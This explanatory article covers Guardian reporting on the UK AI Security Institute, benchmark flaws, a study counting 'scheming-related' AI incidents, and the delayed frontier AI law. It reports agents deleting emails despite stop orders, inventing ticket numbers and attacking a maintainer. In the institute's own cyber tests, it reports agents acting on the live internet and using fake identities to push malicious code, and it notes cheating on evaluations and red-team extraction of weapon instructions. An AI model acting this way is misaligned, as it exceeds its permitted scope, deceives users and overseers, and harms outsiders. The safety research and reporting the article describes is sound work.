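# Robert Booth's Guardian reporting on the UK AI Security Institute and frontier AI regulation

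## Booth's beat, the institute and its change of name

Robert Booth is the UK technology editor of the Guardian, a British daily newspaper. Among other things, he reports on how the British state deals with the most powerful AI systems. This includes the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests them; the law to regulate their developers, which the Labour party promised in 2024 and has not delivered; and the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023.

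### Booth and his colleagues

Booth came to technology from social policy. The Orwell Foundation, which runs British prizes for political writing, says he has covered housing and homelessness for more than two decades. According to Bridgehead Communications' *Robert Booth*, a profile written for press officers, he was previously the Guardian's social affairs correspondent, and his subjects included care workers, poverty, the Covid-19 inquiry and the Grenfell Tower fire. Much of his technology coverage reflects that background, dealing more with what software does to patients, children and public services than with the technology business.

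Booth covers a wide range of subjects. *Robert Booth*, journalist.net's list of his Guardian work from May to August 2026, includes the London mayor's veto of a £50m police contract with the American data company Palantir, an investigation by the regulator Ofcom into TikTok's age checks, and union talks at Google DeepMind. It also includes a study of AI drafting tools that alter the meaning of what their users write. Frontier AI is a small share of the list, with items on a lecture in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted a Nobel-level discovery with AI's help within a year, and on the lifting of US export controls on two Anthropic models. Bridgehead Communications also lists health stories, including one on a Harvard trial in which AI outperformed doctors at emergency triage diagnosis. Bridgehead collects bylines automatically and journalist.net draws on public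 sources, so both lists are better evidence of the breadth of his beat than of his authorship of any single item.

The print edition's bylines confirm that Booth wrote two relevant articles. In *Hundreds of safety tests for AI models are flawed, say experts*, Booth (2025) reported on 4 November on a review of more than 440 benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers and researchers use to score and compare AI models. Scientists from AISI were among the reviewers. In *Scores of parliamentarians push for curbs on most powerful AI*, Booth (2025) reported on 8 December that more than 100 parliamentarians wanted binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

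Other Guardian journalists also cover AI. Dan Milmo has been global technology editor since September 2021 and concentrates on AI, cybersecurity and the large technology companies, according to Live Forever Club's *Dan Milmo*. The political reporters Eleni Courea and Kiran Stacey cover AI as a Westminster story. These colleagues, not Booth, wrote several of the paper's best-known articles on AI regulation and the summits. The division of work is loose, though, and Booth wrote the December article on a campaign by MPs and peers, which is a political story.

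### Frontier AI and binding rules

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models. The term has no fixed technical threshold, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), described the term as contested. It also extended the institute's scope beyond the frontier to narrow systems, which perform a single task, if their potential for harm was high.

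Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by CARE, a Christian campaigning charity. Binding rules are legal duties on AI developers that a public authority can enforce. A company's promise to let government scientists examine a model before release is a voluntary commitment, which the company can drop without breaking any law.

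AISI belongs wholly to the voluntary side of this line.

### What the institute was set up to do

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had started that April with £100 million. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, and Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair of the institute.

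The founding paper gave the new body the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The body was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. One argument for a state body was that testing whether AI could help with weapons or attacks on national infrastructure requires sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Another was the need for independence, because most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results.

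Ministers named four areas for the early tests:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model helps malicious people with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation or the acquisition of weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, effects on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.
- **System safety and security:** how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone sets out to break them.
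- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

Ministers wrote in the paper that "The Institute is not a regulator", and that it would not certify systems as safe or take responsibility for any decision to release them. They used "evaluation" to mean a systematic assessment with no pass mark.

Reporters from the New York Times watched the work in May 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), their article as reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes a "red team", a group that simulates attacks, sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it provides instructions for a biological weapon that it had at first refused to give. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. It reports such failures to the companies,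 which try to fix them. According to the article, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing that April, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

All of this depends on the companies' consent. The Star's article also notes that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. Later in 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a news item on the investment platform AJ Bell's site. If that report is right, Anthropic denied the institute access to a later model within months of giving it unusual access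 in the spring.

Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* reproduces a written question from October 2025 on whether the government would add binding regulatory functions to the institute's advisory role. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In a May 2026 exchange on Westminster Brief, a minister gave much the same answer to an MP who called reliance on voluntary commitments through the institute insufficient. Rules at the point of use apply to whoever deploys a system in a hospital or a bank, and do little to settle what a developer must show before releasing a model.

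At the end of November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. The institute published the text as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read its main conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham responded by seeking an agreement among the G20 countries during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute's advice carried weight with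 the prime minister, who repeated its warning in public, but the institute could not itself require anything of the companies whose systems had prompted the warning.

### Size and money

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing power and over £15 million to award in research grants. In May 2026, the New York Times instead reported roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money. The £360 million cannot be a yearly budget, and would cover about five and a half years at the current rate. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

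In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing and research and for the development of technical standards. The institute's website still describes it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government abolished in 2026.

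Pay is a weak point for the institute. Salaries below the senior leadership stop at £145,000, and many staff turned down far larger packages at AI companies. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government explained the change in a press release the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI, which would lead people to use it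 more and so bring economic growth.

Ministers announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crime and security problems, beginning with ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers also dropped one subject from its work, writing that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

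Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that oversees his department. He argued that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Kyle ended the letter by citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio led, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. The press release's list of examples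 does not include this danger.

The press release of 14 February that set out the institute's sharper mandate also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies the institute tests. The government's Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the agreement separately from the institute. The two sides would share insights on how AI could improve public services and drive scientific work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how government agencies might use the company's assistant, Claude. Ministers wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies.

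Criticism came quickly, most of it about bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that the narrower scope could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and thought that neglecting such cases could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The Independent contrasted the move with Sunak's 2023 statement that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

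Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the American research organisation AI Now, welcomed signs that the institute might examine the use of frontier AI in defence, where models have their own security weaknesses and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear such systems before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships, which is an awkward condition for the institute because it depends on companies for access to their models. The cybersecurity journalist Dan Raywood was more hopeful and saw the change as a chance to bring government departments to a common understanding.

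The government replied that nothing essential had changed. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change", Kyle said in the press release, and Hogarth added that the focus had been on security from the start. Much of the record supports them. Three of the four test areas of 2023 fit easily under the new name, and the institute's current research list includes alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended), control, and autonomy, all of which bear on the earlier concern about loss of control. The institute also studies how AI might influence people's views, so its societal work has not disappeared. But the 2023 list named biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the institute no longer includes them among the research areas it gives as examples. Birtwistle was right on that subject, and "won't change" was inaccurate. Kyle answered part of the complaint in his letter by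 saying where the bias work would go, but a scheme to encourage fairer products is a poor substitute for a government laboratory with early access to the leading models.

The founding paper defined "AI safety" as the prevention of all harms from AI, including social and economic ones, and "AI security" as the protection of AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. By that definition, an AI Security Institute would do a fraction of what AISI does. Kyle used "security" to refer to national security and crime. This is closer to its meaning in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, which refers to a duty to "defend our democratic way of life".

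No Booth story about the renaming has been found. He was using the new name by November 2025, when his report on benchmarks referred to "the government's AI Security Institute". By May 2026, the institute's work was "becoming a blueprint for other governments", according to the New York Times article in The Star. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore are among the countries that have formed similar institutes. When the New York Times visited in 2026, the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, similar in some ways to the British approach.

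## His reports on studies linked to the institute

Booth has reported on two studies connected with AISI. The institute's scientists helped to write the first, a review of benchmarks led from Oxford University. The institute funded the second but did not write it. That study, by a London think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counted cases of AI misbehaviour. It is easy to mistake the institute's funding for authorship. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins, for example, presented the think tank's results as findings from the centre "and UK AI Security Institute".

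### The benchmark review

The review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), splits each benchmark into a task and a scoring method, which together stand in for some ability or quality. For example, the well-known benchmark GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, using school word problems as the task and an exact match with the right answer as the scoring method. The review assesses how far such scores are evidence of what they are meant to measure, a property psychologists call construct validity.

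The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models, the systems behind chatbots, left 2,189. The team then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine human experts in the field, from 14 institutions, read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

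Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". One in eight took its questions entirely from data that was easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only about half offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

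The review's percentages are approximate because two people independently coded only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, with a checklist for each. They want designers to:

- define the quality they are testing
- keep other skills from affecting the score
- choose a representative set of questions
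- state the limits of any data they reuse
- check whether models have already seen the questions in training
- report statistical uncertainty
- analyse the errors models make
- justify the claim that the test measures what it should.

The choice of questions affects what a test measures. For example, an exam meant to be taken without a calculator uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well the model handles larger numbers.

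An example shows why the 16% figure matters. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%. If the questions are a random sample of those the designers might have asked, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 5.5 points, so the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be from 74.5% to 85.5%.

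If a rival model scores 84% on the same questions, it has eight more correct answers. How much that lead means depends on how often the two models' results differ. If they differed on only eight questions and the rival got all eight right, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If they differed on 40 and the rival got 24 of them right to the other model's 16, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A league table listing only 80 and 84 doesn't show which of these happened. A longer test reduces the margin of error, but halving it takes four times as many questions. Only 17.1% of the reviewed benchmarks used any random sampling, so for most of them even this calculation would understate the uncertainty.

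The 16% figure does not mean that published rankings are worthless. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey of AI evaluation, cites it but cautions that not all reported differences are noise. Many comparisons lack the analysis needed to support a strong claim.

### How Booth told it

Booth's article of 4 November 2025 added political context that the paper does not have. He noted that neither the UK nor the US had nationwide AI regulation, so benchmarks were serving as a check on whether new models were safe. He also reported that, in the preceding days, Google had withdrawn its Gemma model after the model generated made-up allegations about a US senator, and Character.AI had barred teenagers from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers, not for consumers looking for facts.

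These cases made the story more urgent, but they are not evidence for the study's findings. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers published up to 2024 and did not trace either failure to a faulty benchmark. Booth told readers that the review did not cover the companies' internal benchmarks, which is its most important limit. He left out how the team chose the papers and most of its advice to designers.

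The print headline, which called hundreds of safety tests "flawed", is right about the scale but misleading about what the tests measure. Alignment, the listed category closest to safety, accounts for 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36. Reasoning accounts for 18.5%, and many others test abilities such as writing code. The online headline, which referred to tests of "AI safety and effectiveness", is more accurate. "Flawed" is fair if readers take it to mean that a test has at least one weakness, not that it is useless.

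### The scheming study

The second article, *Number of AI chatbots ignoring human instructions increasing, study says* (Booth, 2026), appeared as an exclusive on 27 March. It reported nearly 700 cases and a fivefold rise between October and March. The underlying study is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). AISI's Challenge Fund paid for the prototype monitoring system and the drafting of the report.

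The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developer or user intends. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a code editor) that openly ignores an order to stop is misaligned but is not scheming, because its behaviour is not covert. The study calls such behaviour "scheming-related" and counted this broader category.

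The researchers wanted evidence from ordinary use because laboratory tests of scheming have well-known problems. A model may detect that it is being tested, or may be playing a role the experimenters wrote for it. So they collected posts from X, formerly Twitter, that mentioned an AI system, used words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep any doubtful posts, then cut the set to 183,420.

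A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and a scheming-related explanation more plausible than a mundane one. A post could still score 5 if the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. The model gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5. The highest score was 8, given to one incident.

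The only 8 went to an agent that had proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In other cases, an agent removed hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for months made up ticket numbers and review queues for a user's suggested edits.

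Two human experts rated 52 posts to check Claude's scoring. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is a good result for a small sample that the researchers picked themselves, but it doesn't show how many of the 698 are genuine. Of the 183,420 screened posts, 895 passed the final test, fewer than one in 200. If Claude wrongly passed just 0.2% of the screened posts, about 370 of the 895 would be false cases, and a trial on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low.

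The authors also acknowledge that scheming is difficult to tell from malfunction. One coding tool deleted the contents of a user's drive after misreading an instruction to clear a cache. They accept that poor comprehension may explain several of the most damaging cases better than any hidden aim, and that scheming is hard to establish conclusively in any single incident.

### Whether the rise is real

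The fivefold figure compares the first and last months of the period. The authors report it alongside two measures of how much people were posting.

| Posts on X | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

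An overall increase in posting therefore cannot account for the rise. If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, there would have been about 111 in the last month, not 319. A steady rate of false alarms would not explain the rise either, since false alarms would also have grown only 1.7 times. A change in what people post is harder to rule out. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that users may have become better at recognising this behaviour and more inclined to document it with a screenshot.

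Greater use of agents is the more serious alternative explanation. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models during the period. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, incidents would rise fivefold even if the models behaved as before. Ruling this out would require knowing the total number of interactions in which a model could have schemed, and only the companies have anything like that number. The authors acknowledge this, and list wider use, more capable models, changed reporting habits and a greater tendency to scheme as possible causes without choosing among them.

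The study is good evidence that reported incidents rose sharply, but weak evidence that any given model became less obedient. The cause of the rise may matter little to users, who have to clear up the damage from five times as many incidents either way. But it matters a good deal to a regulator deciding whether developers are making worse models.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a sense of how much the total depends on the threshold for counting a case. It lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 25 combine overreach with deception, which is close to the strict meaning of scheming. METR's count and the count of 698 cover different sources and periods, so the lower figure does not show that the higher one is wrong.

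### What the exclusive added and lost

Two of the companies responded to Booth. Google cited its guardrails and the early access it had given outside testers, including AISI. OpenAI said its coding agent should stop before taking higher-risk actions. Booth also quoted Tommy Shaffer Shane, the study's lead author, who compared current systems to slightly untrustworthy junior employees and worried about what would happen when they became far more capable. His comparison conveys the authors' concern to a general reader better than their scoring scale does.

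But Booth called the incidents scheming, while the authors meant the broader category. He did not tell readers that an AI model had judged the incidents, or that most had only just reached the threshold. He also left out the comparison with general posting, which would have strengthened his story, and the authors' warning about wider use of agents, which would have weakened it. He was fairly careful in his opening, where he wrote that such models *appeared* to be growing in number and that reports were surging.

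The headline was less precise. The researchers did not count chatbots and could not say whether a larger share of them was ignoring instructions. "Reports of AI agents defying users rise fivefold" would have matched the finding.

Other outlets took the claim further. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, collects coverage from the two days after Booth's story. One outlet said chatbots were "getting worse at following instructions", and another said AI obedience was "crumbling". In an opinion piece for the website Sify, Satyen K. Bordoloi complained that the report relied on its language to make a case that its data should have made. That is too harsh, since the report discusses the limits of its method at length, but "scheming" is a strong word for a collection in which many incidents may be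 plain disobedience or error.

### The incident in AISI's own tests

Four months later, on 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system on which the institute was testing AI models' hacking abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

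The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In the worst case, one tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, though it conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

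This is far better evidence than a screenshot on X. AISI had complete logs and knew how many runs had passed without trouble. The behaviour also had both elements of scheming, since the agent went beyond its task and tried to disguise what it had done. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, as it routinely did at the time to measure a model's full ability. The rate of roughly one Mythos 5 run in five is therefore a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

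AISI accepted part of the blame. Errors in the set-up led some agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, although others misbehaved when it clearly did. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time, and that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. The last admission is more awkward because, according to its list of publications, AISI had reported on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Cheating on a test is less serious than approaching strangers, but it was a reason to expect agents to look for routes their testers had not intended.

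The early reports left open whether the model knew its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

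### Scrutiny of the institute

The day after the disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote "It happened again" and noted that this time a government body had been running the test. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) grouped it with what he had been calling "genie behavior". Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents only days earlier, and according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, some commentators wondered whether those were a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI's disclosure makes that harder to believe, since a public body had little to gain by publicising a failure in its own laboratory.

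AISI was not the only tester with such problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests built by a different partner. The testers had told the model that it had no internet connection, but had left one open by mistake. AISI chose to take that risk when it opened the connection on purpose.

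By the autumn, Taylor (2026) had asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in The House, a magazine about Parliament, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. The incident offers evidence for both answers. The institute exists to anticipate dangerous behaviour but failed to contain it, and an outside volunteer, not an AISI safeguard, stopped the worst attempt. On the other hand, the institute detected the activity itself, published an account within a week and then investigated a danger that the companies' customers may one day face. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the same general kind of attack in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

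The failures were in engineering and judgement, and AISI has begun to correct them. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. In its security update of 1 October, AISI acknowledged that work remained.

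The lack of independence is harder to fix. On 23 October AISI (2026), which had run the test, published its findings on the model's behaviour, and Anthropic, which had built the model, released a separate analysis the same day. In August AISI had said that it also intended to have METR conduct an outside review, but that they were still working out its scope.

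## The promised frontier AI law and the campaign for it

A law could give AISI or another public body the authority over developers that AISI now lacks. Labour promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto. The new government was vaguer when it set out its programme in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024. It said it would seek "the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it named no bill. By early December 2026 it had still not introduced one.

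### Promises and delays

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said on 26 July 2024 that the government remained committed to AI legislation and would soon consult on it. He also said the legislation would make the voluntary codes on frontier AI statutory and require the companies to release their safety data. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, collected these statements in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025). By her account, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, repeated Kyle's commitment word for word a year later. The consultation had not opened, and when Olney asked for a date, the government replied with a general statement about well-designed regulation.

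Booth's colleagues Eleni Courea, Kiran Stacey and Dan Milmo wrote the Guardian's two main stories on the delay, published in February and June 2025. According to the first, ministers had delayed the bill while they tried to align themselves with the Trump administration. According to the second, Kyle now wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright, and it would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. That session began in 2026 and has brought no frontier AI bill either.

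### The December 2025 exclusive

On 8 December 2025, three months after Liz Kendall replaced Kyle, Booth reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a call for binding rules. The call was organised by ControlAI, a nonprofit that also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Booth quoted four of the parliamentarians.

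Des Browne, a Labour peer and former defence secretary, thought superintelligence would be the most dangerous development since nuclear weapons, and that only international cooperation could prevent a reckless race to build it. Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer and former environment minister, complained that governments were far behind AI companies. He wanted Britain to champion an international ban on superintelligence until people understood how to contain it. Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford, was also worried about more immediate harms, such as damage to mental health and the environment. He asked for an independent watchdog over public sector use of AI, and for minimum testing standards that companies would have to meet before releasing a model.

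The most detailed proposal came from Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister under Rishi Sunak. He wanted global rules that worked as "tripwires". Once a model reached a certain level of power, its maker would have to show that it had been tested, had an off switch and could be retrained. Less powerful models would be exempt, which answers the complaint that regulation would burden every small software firm. But these rules depend on measuring a model's power, and the benchmark review that Booth had covered a month earlier shows how uncertain such measurements are. If a model's score could plausibly be five points higher or lower, a company just below the threshold could easily argue that the rules do not apply to it.

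These four people were asking for quite different things. The statement is more modest than Goldsmith's position. In the version ControlAI publishes, the signatories warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", but they ask only that the UK keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Signing it therefore does not imply support for a ban. Roughly a quarter of the names on ControlAI's list belong to members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on the bill, and well under half are MPs. Booth did tell readers that the group included members of these legislatures.

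### Who spoke, and for whom

All four politicians supported the campaign. Booth also quoted ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti. A DSIT spokesperson told him that AI was "already regulated" in the UK and that the government's position had not changed. The story included no response from an AI company and no assessment of either position by a lawyer or economist without a stake in the campaign. Such sourcing is common in exclusives about campaigns, but it gives readers only a press-office statement to weigh against a well-argued case.

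The article opened by linking the government's slowness to lobbying by the technology industry. It relied on Miotti's assertion that companies were lobbying the British and American governments to stall regulation as premature. That is plausible, and Miotti may well know of such efforts, but Booth cited no records of meetings and no official who said that lobbying had changed a decision. Earlier stories by his colleagues offered other explanations, the government's wish to stay aligned with Washington and the dispute over copyright. Writing in the New Statesman that June, the Oxford researchers Jirotka and Grieman (2025) suspected that ministers feared "hobbling a potential cash cow", and hopes of growth from AI could lead a government to delay a law without any lobbying.

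Booth described ControlAI as the coordinator of the campaign and named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among its backers. He did not say how much Tallinn or anyone else had given, and the group's campaign page does not discuss its funding. Besides gathering names, ControlAI says that it drafted a full bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office, and that it is looking for a parliamentarian to introduce it.

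DSIT's reply is accurate about the use of AI, which data protection, equality and sector rules already cover. But *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the government has avoided regulating the technology itself. Labour had promised in 2024 to fill this gap, so pointing to the existing rules did not answer the campaign.

### The case for waiting

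Booth's article gave little space to the arguments against an early law, some of which are good. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness told a committee that "static forms of regulation" may not suit a technology that changes this quickly. The witness preferred to build public-sector expertise first, through AISI and other bodies, and then regulate quickly where things went wrong. Europe's experience gives this some support. Jirotka and Grieman, who were critical of the government's hesitation, noted that less than a year after the EU's AI Act came into force, people were already seriously discussing whether to simplify it. A British law passed in late 2024 would also have come before the widespread use of AI agents, which caused most of the alarm in 2026.

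The argument is weaker against the duties Kyle had in mind. Requirements to disclose safety data or let government scientists test a model do not depend on the kind of model, so they go out of date much more slowly than detailed technical standards.

Another argument is that Britain needs foreign models more than their makers need Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece in UnHerd, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Late access matters for security because defenders use the same models to find and fix software flaws. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the 7%. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how many more releases companies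 might delay or withhold under stricter rules, though the EU differs in other ways too.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, offered a much less convincing reason in autumn 2026. At the Labour conference he claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, asked lawyers about the claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners.

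Copyright is also a poor defence against a model trained abroad. The closest British courts have come to the issue is Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. British copyright law and Britain's shortage of data centres would both do little to stop a superintelligent system built in California.

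### A new government and a bill to ban superintelligence

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his government abolished DSIT. By 12 October, the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade were jointly publishing the AI minister's speeches, including Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Narayan had a seat in the Cabinet, which gave AI more senior representation than it had within DSIT, but the government did not revive the bill.

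Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of ControlAI's listed supporters, was due to present his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. The bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI and was meant as a first step towards international rules. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government refused to back it because it did not consider a ban the "right approach". The government was, however, exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government help, and Figueiredo judged that this one was unlikely to.

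Other parliamentarians asked for different powers in the same fortnight. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that a group of peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers and chaired by Sobel, published a report calling for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

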